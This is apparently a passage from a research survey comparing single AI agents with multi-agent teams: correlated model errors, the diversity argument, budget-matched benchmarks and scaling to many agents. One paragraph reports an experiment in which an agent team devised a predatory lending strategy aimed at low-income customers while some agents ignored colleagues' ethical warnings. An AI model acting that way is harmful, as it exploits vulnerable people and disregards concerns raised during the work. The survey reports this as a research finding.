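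*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) cautions that a large gap between coverage and the best model's score need not mean that combining models would bring a large gain. Suppose three identical models each have an independent 60% chance of solving each task. Their measured coverage would be 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, but no router could score above 60% on average, because no model is better than the others at any task. A verifier could identify the extra correct answers, but it could do the same with three attempts by one model.

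To show real specialisation, researchers would have to run each model several times on each task and check that the same model consistently does best, because a single run per model can't separate lasting differences in skill from luck.

### How often models fail together

In Chen's test, 67 models all failed on 5.2% of the competition mathematics problems. If failures were independent, adding models would quickly cover almost every task. Ten models that each failed half the time, for example, would all fail on fewer than one task in a thousand.

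*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, covering 71 models on HELM and 349 on one run by Hugging Face. The average rate across pairs of models was 60% on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%, respectively.

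Models shared more of their mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This limits what a group can gain by combining the best available models, because models that make the same mistakes are less able to correct each other.

This measure matters most for voting, since models that agree on a wrong answer can outvote one that is right. It is less useful for judging coverage, because it considers only the questions both models got wrong and not how often that happens. Two models could give the same answer every time they are both wrong, yet very rarely be wrong on the same question.

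Measuring how often pairs of models fail together also doesn't determine how many tasks a larger group covers, meaning tasks on which at least one model succeeds. For example, two groups of three models might each be tested on four tasks. In the first group, all three models succeed on one task, and a different pair fails on each of the other three. In the second group, all three fail on one task, and a different single model fails on each of the others. In both groups, every model fails twice and every pair fails together once, but the first group covers all four tasks and the second covers only three.

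Chen proves the general version of this point: for three or more models, no statistic about pairs can determine how often the whole group fails. This limitation affects real models too. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the pairwise correlations and predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of the mathematics problems, compared with an estimated actual rate of 5.2%. That estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

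Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether better models become more alike. Comparing raw agreement would be misleading, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if they fail independently. An earlier measure corrects for this with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

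If the two models agreed on 91% of questions, κ would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. CAPA, a measure developed by Goel and colleagues, has the same form but counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave each option.

They applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. To avoid comparing strong models with weak ones, they divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group that came from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions seemed to explain little of it. Shared training data is another possible cause.

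Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier on multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how today's agents fail on week-long programming tasks. But they undermine the assumption that models from different companies fail independently, which the example above relied on to get a coverage of 88.

### Whether models have the same ideas

For tasks without one right answer, a group of models is useful if its members have different ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and compared the lists. The average similarity between different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked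 for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

But answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, so they should be more similar than unrelated answers even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original same-request pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained after allowing for shared topic and format. Neither team collected human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether people's answers would have been much more varied.

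Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers, but the rest included many rarer comparisons, such as a glacier, a calligrapher and a pickpocket. Much of this variety came from five models that often offered several metaphors at once. Changing the prompt also made answers more varied. This weakens the case for buying access to more models, since a user may get many of the same extra ideas by asking one model differently.

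### The argument from diversity

The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) that major intellectual advances will come from diverse groups of AI agents rather than one superintelligent model. They give three reasons, taken from research on human groups. Diverse groups consider more possible solutions. They also keep unpopular ideas alive for longer, as when a few researchers continued to suspect that bacteria caused ulcers after most had settled on stomach acid. And some members can take risks while others check the evidence, whereas one researcher would find it hard to do both well at once.

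Singer and Garzino Demo accept that diversity causes friction and slows communication in human groups, but expect AI groups to avoid most of these problems. AI agents don't resent one another, but they can still be bad at pooling what they know, as the hidden-fact experiment by Li, Naito and Shirado showed.

The first of their three reasons relies on a theorem that the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". In the theorem, a problem has a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, and one solution is the best. A problem solver starts at some solution and moves to a better one if it can find one. Members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the solution.

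The theorem has three main assumptions:

- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- From every solution except the best, at least one type of solver can find an improvement.
- One type of solver has a higher average score than every other type.

If a large pool contains many copies of each of a limited number of types, then for suitable group and pool sizes, a group drawn at random will outperform a group of the pool's highest scorers.

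Two different solvers can do better than two copies of the stronger one. Suppose four designs have values of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Solver A can improve design 1 to design 3 and design 2 to design 4, but can't improve design 3. Solver B can only improve design 3 to design 4. A has the higher average score, so choosing the two top scorers from a large pool gives two copies of A, which both get stuck at design 3 if they start at design 1. A and B working together always reach design 4.

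In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson called Hong and Page's arguments fundamentally flawed and an example of the misuse of mathematics in social science. One problem is that the theorem's assumptions already contain most of its conclusion. The "best" group fails because it consists of copies of one solver, while a large enough random group almost certainly includes every type and so, by the second assumption, can't get stuck. Thompson also argued that the theorem shows the value of random selection rather than of diversity. Romaniega (2023) extended the criticism to the political theorist Hélène Landemore's use of the theorem to defend democracy, and argued that she and Page had misstated its conditions.

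*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) defends the theorem against Thompson's mathematical criticisms, which it calls wrong, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity. It argues that she misunderstood how social scientists use mathematics, but grants that her discussion of randomness is valuable. Singer's reply to Thompson, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), argues that random selection helps in Hong and Page's model because it produces diverse groups.

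The theorem shows that a team of copies of the best solver can do worse than a mixed team, which matters to anyone planning to run a hundred copies of one model. It doesn't show that diverse groups usually beat able ones, because a group of able solvers can also be diverse, and a random group of poor solvers may lack the skill the problem requires.

The theorem is also about solvers that continue one another's work, so it doesn't directly support routing whole tasks. It assumes that every solver can recognise an improvement, which amounts to giving the group a perfect verifier. Its second assumption is hard to check for language models. Even if all 67 models fail a problem alone, one might be able to solve it by extending another's partial solution, and coverage figures can't rule that out.

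Singer and Garzino Demo propose three ways to make a group of models diverse: varying the randomness of each model's sampling, giving agents different roles through prompts, and using models with different training data or architectures. They argue that the experts inside a mixture-of-experts model aren't diverse enough, because developers train them together for a single goal, and that asking one model to criticise itself doesn't help enough either, because the critic has the same gaps in its knowledge as the writer.

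Although sampling a model with more randomness or giving it different roles can help it find an answer it could reach but rarely does, neither can supply a fact or skill the model lacks. If self-criticism fails because the writer and critic have the same gaps, an "economist" and a "political theorist" played by one model have the same problem. If no member of a group has general capability, the useful differences between members would have to come mainly from training, architecture or tools.

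Singer and Garzino Demo expect models with different architectures to make less similar errors, and suggest combining the usual transformer with an alternative such as Mamba. Earlier preliminary results from Goel and colleagues suggest that switching to Mamba may not be enough to make models' errors more diverse. Training data may matter more, but developers who want a strong general model have good reason to train on as much of the same useful material as they can get.

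## Teams of agents compared with a single agent

The members of a team exchange information as they work, unlike models behind a router, so a team may be able to do things that no member can do alone. In comparisons with single agents, teams have performed anywhere from much better to much worse, and both gains and losses can arise at any stage of a team's work.

### One round of teamwork

Suppose a company wants a program that converts its old accounting files to a new format. A lead agent assigns one worker agent to study the old files, another to write the converter and a third to write tests. Each worker has its own context, the text its model can read at once. The workers report back, and the lead checks their work and merges it into one program. If the program fails its tests, the lead starts another round.

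Splitting a task lets agents search in parallel. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues examined step-by-step records of agents at work. On finance tasks, a single agent ran one search at a time, starting with merger news and then company filings, and did not search widely enough. A team with a coordinator could run several searches at once.

Other tasks cannot be usefully divided among agents. In Minecraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite into place and crafting the wall. A coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

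When agents work in separate contexts, each has less to read. A single agent accumulates search results, error messages and abandoned ideas, and its model may overlook something important among them. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, gives this as its main reason for separating planning from coding, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. A single agent has to keep track of both the overall goal and the current task, and it can drift from the goal during long jobs.

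An agent with a short context may not know about a requirement that applies to the whole task. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme, in which a bank asked for ways to increase its margins on new loans. A single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it recognised this as predatory lending. A team produced a strategy aimed at customers in low-income areas. The team scored 0.8 out of 1 for commercial results and 0.35 for ethics, while the single agent scored 0.1 and 1.0. The researchers found that agents with narrow jobs, such as calculating projections, did not consider the whole problem, and that some ignored emails from agents that raised ethical concerns. A team could overlook a technical requirement, such as a limit on a program's size, in the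 same way.

An agent can send another agent a discovery while it is still useful, but the message helps only if the recipient waits for it. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) let some lead agents keep working while their workers ran. With few instructions, these leads often acted on partial results or ended the task before the workers had finished. Their teams scored about 6 points lower than teams whose leads waited.

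Agents can check a worker agent's output using different information. Cursor tried giving one reviewer the worker's full transcript, another only the finished output and a third only the codebase. None caught every mistake, but together they were more reliable. If no reviewer catches a mistake, other agents may build on it.

Merging the agents' opinions can then undo some of the gains. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Cao, di Nolfo and colleagues found that teams that organise themselves usually couldn't match their best member. This was true even when the agents knew which member was the expert, because they tended to average the expert's opinion with everyone else's, as Infobae reports.

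Agents that write code may also make incompatible changes. At Cursor, two planners sometimes built the same idea in different places without knowing it. Wilson Lin of Cursor describes a test in which an old and a new version of the company's system tried to rebuild the database program SQLite with the same models and the same amount of time. Conflicting edits badly slowed the old version, while every configuration of the new one passed the whole test suite. Cursor was testing its own product, but the result suggests that a team's organisation can matter a great deal even when its models stay the same.

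### The equivalence argument

If all the members of a team are copies of one model, a single agent with enough time and memory could in principle do everything the team does, including producing every message the team would have sent. It could write the assignments as the lead, do each worker's task in turn, and then check and merge the results.

Tran and Kiela, two researchers at Stanford University, give a formal version in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. As in the data processing inequality, C is the full context and M is the messages computed from it. Let Pₑ(X) be the lowest probability of error that any method can achieve by looking only at X. A single agent that has C can generate M exactly as the team would, then apply the team's rule for turning M into an answer. It therefore makes errors no more often than the team, and it may also have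 better options, so

Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M)

Tran and Kiela compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that require several steps of reasoning. The teams included debates, parallel workers, and a planner followed by a chain of workers. The single agent and the team had the same budget of thinking tokens, which covered intermediate reasoning but not prompts or final answers. The single agent was the best, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, at every budget except 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning.

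However, a model that overlooks facts in a long text effectively works from a degraded version of C, and a team's messages may contain more information about the answer than that version does. Tran and Kiela therefore expected teams to become competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly.

A context limit alone does not show that a task needs several agents, because a single agent does not have to keep everything in its context. A harness could have one agent finish a role, save its messages to a file, clear its context and start the next role. This would be equivalent to running a team's members one at a time.

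Deadlines are harder for a single agent to overcome, because playing six roles one after another can take far longer than running six agents at once. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) compared a team with a single agent on a route-planning task. With one floor to plan, their median times were similar, and the team cost $0.23 per run compared with $0.16 for the single agent. With two floors, the median time was 595 seconds for a team of six agents and 1,200 seconds for the single agent. If the routes were due in 15 minutes, only the team would typically finish on time. The difference is in speed, since a typical single agent would also finish if it had another five minutes.

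OpenAI used about 10,000 agents in its work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and their main benefit seems to have been speed. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he would give the multi-agent approach less than 10% of the credit and attributed the result mainly to the power of the underlying model.

The equivalence argument also fails when team members have different weights, tools or private data. Tools are the easiest difference to remove, since a developer can usually give them all to the single agent. Private data may be impossible to combine, for example if two hospitals can't share their records, but the single agent then lacks permission rather than ability. Different weights are the most important exception for general intelligence, because a model that can't read circuit diagrams can't imitate one that can, however much time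 it has.

Many existing teams don't have any of these advantages. *The Illusion of the Swarm*, by lambpetros, reports that researchers at the University of British Columbia converted many multi-agent systems into single agents with skills. The single agents produced output of comparable quality, using 53.7% fewer tokens and 49.5% less time.

### Results from 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues ran one of the broadest controlled comparisons. They tested a single agent and four team designs on six benchmarks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 configurations. Teams and single agents had the same tools, prompts and limit on total steps.

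In the independent design, agents worked separately and an aggregator joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator assigned and reviewed work. In the decentralised design, agents debated until they reached a consensus. The hybrid design had an orchestrator but also let workers message each other directly.

The table gives the change in average success rate relative to a single agent.

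| Benchmark | Task | Worst team design | Best team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | −35% | +9.2% |
| WorkBench | Common business activities | −11% | +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software problems | −15% | −2% |
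| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | −70.0% | −39.1% |

PlanCraft tasks are sequential because each step changes the inventory that the next step depends on. The single agent succeeded on 56.8% of them and the independent team on 17.0%. In finance, where agents could research different parts of a question separately, even the worst team design did much better than the single agent.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of what predicts a team's performance. The results suggested that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Strong agents have less room to improve, while the overhead of coordination remains. The journal version is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

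The 45% figure describes a tendency, and the study's own averages include exceptions. Single agents averaged 62.9% on WorkBench, yet the decentralised team did slightly better. On BrowseComp-Plus, single agents averaged only 31.8%, and the centralised team improved on this by just 0.2%.

The statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in performance on data left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² of 0.373), but it correctly predicted the best of the five designs in 87% of the held-out configurations. Six benchmarks are a small basis for general rules about which tasks suit teams, and Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each of the two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

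Kim and colleagues calculated an error amplification of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised teams, whose orchestrator could catch mistakes before they reached the final answer. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* described the higher figure as errors compounding up to 17 times faster than with a single agent.

The two figures estimate how much extra computational work comes from failures of coordination, not how often teams give wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also compared failure rates directly and found that teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. At 1.2, for example, a team would fail 60% of the tasks if a single agent failed 50%. Checking by an orchestrator still helped, but its effect on finished tasks was far smaller than one would expect from the larger figures.

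### Equal costs and higher budgets

*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) tested a common design in which a planner sets goals, an executor acts and a critic corrects mistakes. All three roles used the same 7-billion-parameter model with fixed weights. The researchers improved the prompts with an automated search, which used the same number of model calls for the team as for a single agent.

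On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator called ALFWorld, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed and failed seven that the single agent solved, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team also had the advantage of 1.8 times as many calls per task during the test, so the study's "equal inference cost" applies only to the search for better prompts.

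Dylan and colleagues also found that neither the planner nor the critic changed the executor's decisions. The search had left both roles' custom prompts empty, so they ran with default prompts. On a shopping benchmark, the team averaged 0.185 out of 1 and the single agent averaged 0.245, but this difference could also be due to chance. These results are evidence against having one small model fill three roles, but they are weaker evidence about teams of stronger models or teams in which each agent investigates something different.

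Samway and colleagues used stronger models and a task with more to investigate. In ProgramBench, an agent receives a program and its documentation. It can run the program but can't read its code, and it must write a new program that behaves the same way. Teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored higher than a single Sol agent, but cost three to seven times as much. They also usually took longer, between 1.4 and 3.8 times as long depending on how the lead agent managed its workers.

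Planning was the best use of the workers. When they only explored the original program and the lead then wrote and tested the new one itself, the team matched the score of a team that delegated every stage, at half the cost. Samway and colleagues measured the value of extra spending as

η = (R_team − R_solo) / (C_team − C_solo)

where R is the score and C the cost. Planning gained 3.8 points for each extra $100, compared with at most 2.4 for any other use of workers. Planning workers could also be cheap. A Sol lead with workers that used Luna, a cheaper model, achieved 47.5% of the all-Sol team's gain for 13.9% of the added cost. When Luna workers wrote the code, however, the team scored lower than Sol working alone.

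This advantage depended on the task. Another benchmark supplies a program's file layout and an outline of its functions. On that benchmark, delegating the coding helped most because much of the planning was already done.

Samway and colleagues deliberately didn't match budgets, so the teams' larger budgets may explain some or all of the gain. The gains were also largest on easy tasks, but one would expect them to be largest on hard tasks if teams were mainly doing work that a single agent could not.

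*AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) focuses on how agents hand over their work. Each assignment in its system specifies the expected output, the conditions for accepting it and any assignments that depend on it. Another agent reviews the result, and dependent work can't begin until that agent accepts it. This is meant to prevent agents from building on mistakes in unreviewed work.

AutoSwarm completed more of 20 long programming tasks than single agents using the same models, but Li and his co-authors ran each configuration only twice, so each success rate is based on 40 attempts. They also report that AutoSwarm did better than single agents on Plancraft, the crafting benchmark on which all of Kim and colleagues' teams did worse than single agents. The newer experiment used both a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a different way of organising the team, so we can't tell which change mattered.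 The result does suggest that teams don't inevitably do worse on this task.

### Training agents to cooperate

Most agent teams use models that were trained to work alone. According to Understanding AI, Brown explained that messages from other agents disrupted the reasoning of earlier models, and OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents.

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, studied this kind of training with two small models, of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They trained groups of four identical agents with no leader and no assigned roles. Each agent decided when to send a message and when to read the messages it had received. If any agent found the right answer, the whole team earned the reward

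R = 1 − 0.25u

where u is the share of its token allowance that the team used. If no agent succeeded, the reward was zero. A team therefore always earned more by succeeding than by failing, and more by succeeding with fewer tokens. The shared reward mattered, because agents that earned rewards only for their own success had less reason to help each other, and cooperation suffered.

In one task, each agent had a private number and the team had to produce a sorted list of all the numbers. With eight agents, the trained teams solved more than 25 times as many problems as the best alternative. This shows a large improvement in communication, but not in reasoning, since sorting the numbers is simple once one agent has them all.

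In the other task, which was closer to research, agents searched for an exit in a branching maze, each exploring its own copy. The largest version had 391 rooms, and a full search could take up to 780 moves, usually more than a single agent could make within its token allowance. By telling each other which branches they had searched, the trained agents reduced repeated work by almost half and beat best-of-N by up to 9.4 percentage points. Jha and colleagues matched the training and token budgets, so extra computation can't explain the gain. But any agent could have found the exit alone with a larger allowance or better luck, so this is a gain in efficiency rather than a clear case of joint capability.

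### A game that only the team finished

The best evidence for joint capability comes from the paper *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, released on 17 September 2026 by Park, Kontonis and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley. They tested teams of agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which a player has to work out the rules, the goal and the controls without instructions, by playing.

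All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had no assigned roles. They shared a log of their findings and had to choose different approaches at the start. An agent was supposed to adopt another's approach only if that approach had produced a clearly better result, and to keep at least one variation of its own. Teams of five cleared every level in 8.0% of trials, averaged across 25 games. The best of five independent agents did so in 2.2%, and it took 33 independent agents to match the teams.

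One game, LP85, accounts for much of this gain. Single agents finished it in none of 64 trials, while teams of five finished it in 13 of 20. The difference is far too large to be chance, even allowing for LP85 being the most favourable of 25 games.

A single agent might occasionally succeed despite the 64 failures. If its chance of success were 4.6%, it would fail 64 times in a row about 5% of the time. Even at that rate, five independent agents would produce at least one success only about 21% of the time, and it would take 23 agents to reach 65%. Repeated attempts therefore can't explain what the teams of five achieved.

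Park and colleagues also gave one agent five times the usual number of game actions, equal to the whole team's allowance, and its success rate on LP85 peaked at 10%. This equalized actions but not every other resource. Across all the games, teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. But matching the teams' results with more independent agents would have taken several times as many tokens as the teams used.

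On LP85, the team meets the working definition of joint capability because it finished a task that none of its members finished alone, and did so by exchanging information. But the patchwork hypothesis needs a stronger kind of joint capability. The agents were copies, so the equivalence argument still applies. A single agent might have succeeded if its harness had periodically cleared its context and given it a log of earlier findings, and running one agent for longer doesn't test that. The result also covers only one game. The team got past the practical limits of an older model there, but later single models have passed many of those limits too. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now do well on ARC-AGI-3.

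Two other tasks offer evidence that communication can improve results. The first was to pack irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. Park and colleagues ran 60 single agents and 20 teams of three for three hours each, so the total number of agents was the same. The best single agent scored 0.883 and the best team scored 0.945, above the previous record of 0.894.

According to the winning team's log, one agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied cells, but its program was too slow. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message and made a more thorough search fast enough to use. A third extended the rule to count contact with the walls as well. Other teams and the strongest single agent had tried parts of the same approach but had not got as far.

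The second task was to make the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. After 96 hours, a team of four agents using GPT-5.6 Sol had reduced the program to 1,957 bytes. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461 bytes. The comparisons in both tasks use the best runs, which is reasonable when the aim is a record but gives less evidence of how a typical team would perform.

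### How sharing progress helps

Park and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. Suppose a task has m stages and k agents, and agent i takes Xᵢⱼ hours to complete stage j. Independent agents finish when the fastest of them has completed every stage:

T_best = minᵢ (Xᵢ₁ + … + Xᵢₘ)

If the agents share each success, all of them can move to the next stage as soon as one finishes the current stage:

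T_team = minᵢ Xᵢ₁ + … + minᵢ Xᵢₘ

Suppose one agent would take one hour on the first stage of a task and five on the second, while another would take five and then one. Either would need six hours alone, but together they need only two. In this model, the team is never slower than its fastest member, and it has no advantage when there is only one stage.

The model assumes agents can recognise a success and pass it on with no overhead. It also assumes they keep searching independently after sharing. If they all follow the same idea, five agents may achieve little more than one.

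The model explains a team's speed better than its joint capability, because a lone agent in the model always finishes eventually. The result from the agent given extra actions on LP85 suggests that something besides a shortage of time held single agents back. That agent may have settled on a wrong theory of the game that a teammate's discovery could have corrected, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

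### Why the findings conflict

The main comparisons differ in so many ways that their conflicting results need not contradict each other.

| Study | Task | Models | Budget rule | Result for teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Six kinds of agent work | Nine, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Same maximum number of steps | From 80.8% better to 70.0% worse |
| *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* | Multi-step questions | Four, including Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same thinking tokens | Usually no better than a single agent |
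| Dylan and colleagues | Household and shopping tasks | One 7-billion-parameter model | Same calls while improving prompts | No significant difference |
| Samway and colleagues | Rebuilding programs | GPT-5.6 family | Unmatched | Higher scores at 3 to 7 times the cost |
| Li and colleagues, *AutoSwarm* | Long programming tasks | Three, including GPT-5.6 Luna | Same model and number of runs | More tasks completed |
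| Jha and colleagues | Sharing numbers and searching mazes | Qwen3, 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters | Same training and token allowances | Up to 9.4 points above best-of-N in mazes |
| Park and colleagues | Unfamiliar games | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same actions per agent | 8.0% of games cleared, compared with 2.2% |

An important difference between the tasks is whether agents can check their progress. The games show when a player clears a level, and the packing and digit tasks give scores, so agents can tell which discoveries are worth adopting. Park and colleagues found no benefit from teamwork on Terminal-Bench, whose official checks run only after the agents have finished. Teams of two succeeded on 60.7% of its tasks, while at least one of two independent agents succeeded on 62.4%. The independent agents had an advantage because they submitted two answers and only one had to pass the official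 checks.

A test that gives a team and a single agent the same small budget can favour the single agent, even if a larger equal budget would favour the team. When Park and colleagues divided one agent's usual number of actions among five, the team did worse than the single agent on both games they tested, because none of the five had enough actions to learn much. In the digit task, the team was behind for about the first hour.

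A single agent and a team given the same reasoning budget may not use the same amount of it. Tran and Kiela found that single agents using Gemini 2.5 produced much less visible reasoning than their budget allowed, while teams produced more because they called the model several times. Prompting the single agent to analyse a question in more detail before answering often improved its accuracy. Some apparent gains from teamwork may therefore come from using more of the available budget.

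Technical failures can have an even larger effect. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes a comparison of airline customer-service agents in which a team at first appeared to be 16.3 percentage points better than a single agent. But 69 of the single agent's 144 runs had ended in an error and been counted as failures. Excluding those runs left the team 7 points behind, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

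The structure of the task explains much of the remaining difference in results. Teams did well when agents could investigate separate parts of a problem or build on one another's partial solutions, and badly when a short sequence of dependent steps was split into unnecessary roles. This is why the clearest gains come from work such as exploring an unfamiliar program or improving a packing method, while planner and critic roles did not help with the household tasks.

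These gains may not extend to tasks without reliable feedback. Park and colleagues leave open whether communication helps as much when feedback is rare, unreliable or subjective. A team shrinking a program can count the bytes after every change, but a team writing a legal argument or choosing a business strategy may not know for months whether an idea helped. General intelligence includes a lot of work like this, and without a score to check ideas against, a team can more easily adopt a confident member's mistake.

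## What happens as more agents are added

Developers can now run hundreds or thousands of agents on one task, far more than the small teams in most comparisons. A larger group may get the same results sooner. It may also get results that a smaller group never would, however long it worked. Only the second advantage would let a group of AI systems do things that its members can't do alone.

### Speed, reach and deadlines

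If 100 agents outscore ten only because they work faster, the ten will eventually catch up. The 100 might also have more reach, meaning that the ten would level off at a lower score however long they ran. An experiment that stops at a deadline can't distinguish speed from reach, because it records only the scores at that moment.

Suppose 100 agents need 90 minutes to find a fault in a program and ten agents need five hours. After two hours, only the larger group has found the fault, and the smaller group looks incapable. The only way to tell whether the smaller group is incapable or just slower is to let it keep working.

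Anthropic tested groups of Claude Opus 5.5 agents of different sizes, according to Understanding AI, which describes results from the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. With two hours to work, groups of 100 agents did far better than groups of 10 or 30. Given more time, the smaller groups caught up, which suggests that the additional 70 to 90 agents mostly added speed. Going from one agent to ten improved results much more than adding agents beyond the tenth.

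The distinction between being slow and being unable matters less when a task has a fixed deadline. If a flood will reach a town in six hours, a group that needs ten hours to plan the evacuation might as well be unable to plan it.

Faster work can also lead to new abilities when the agents do AI research. Understanding AI points out that a large group of agents running AI experiments doesn't become more intelligent itself, but it can help produce a more intelligent model. The new ability would be in that model's weights, so a single agent could use it without the group. Noam Brown of OpenAI doubts that this will make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, though he has not ruled out a threefold improvement.

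### Many small teams or one large team

Wang and colleagues ran experiments on 12 tasks. One was the formal mathematics exercise on which ten teams reached 54.8 points and 100 lone agents reached 19.0. Others included writing fast code for graphics processors, locating a source of groundwater pollution and designing a stiff beam. Agents worked for 12 hours on every task except one cybersecurity task, which lasted six. All the agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters.

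For each task, Wang and colleagues ran about 100 agents working alone and ten teams of ten. Teammates shared a forum but had no manager or assigned roles. On four tasks, they also ran larger teams of up to 100 agents. Each team's score was the best score any member achieved.

The best of ten teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Averaged over all 12, the teams' lead was 10% with ten agents on each side (a single team against ten lone agents) and 27% with 100. The lone agents' results levelled off sooner than the teams' as more agents were added. On every task, the first 50 lone agents produced at least 81% of the gain from all 100.

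Wang and colleagues tried putting 100 agents in one team on four tasks. Ten teams of ten beat the large team on all four, by 8% to 30%. On two of the tasks, the large team scored below the best of 100 agents that had never communicated.

The best team size depended on the task. The table shows results for two tasks. In Graph Node Classification, agents write a program that predicts the category of each item in a network. In KDA Chunk Forward, they speed up the code for one layer of a neural network.

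| Arrangement of 100 agents | Graph Node Classification (points out of 100) | KDA Chunk Forward (calls per millisecond) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lone agents | 81.5 | 11.8 |
| 20 teams of five | 77.6 | 13.9 |
| 10 teams of ten | 95.1 | 16.5 |
| 2 teams of 50 | 100.0 | 14.5 |

Wang and colleagues think large teams suffer because their members converge on one solution. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying spreads a good idea quickly through a team of ten, but it can lead a team of 100 to spend its whole budget on one idea, when ten separate teams could pursue ten.

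The forum may have contributed to the problem. Teams of 64 or more wrote thousands of posts, but the forum's index listed only the newest 100 titles and any unread posts. The evidence is limited because each task had at most two teams of 100. A single team of 100 on KDA Chunk Forward used 140 data-centre processors for 12 hours.

Teams did worse with a manager. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an agent that assigned work to nine others and collected their reports. The workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's findings only through it. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team without a manager scored 76.5.

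### A statistical model of parallel teams

Wang and colleagues explain the success of small teams with a model of best-of-N, in which an attempt can be either one agent's work or one team's. They assume that attempts are independent and that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected best score is then

V(B) ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln(B/c))

- V(B) is the expected best score on a budget of B agents.
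- μ is the average score of one attempt.
- σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary between attempts.
- c is the number of agents that one attempt uses, so it is 1 for a lone agent and 10 for a team of ten.
- B/c is therefore the number of attempts, and ln is the natural logarithm.

The square root estimates how many standard deviations the best attempt will be above the average. It is too high for small numbers of attempts, giving 2.15 instead of the exact 1.54 for ten attempts, and 3.03 instead of 2.51 for 100.

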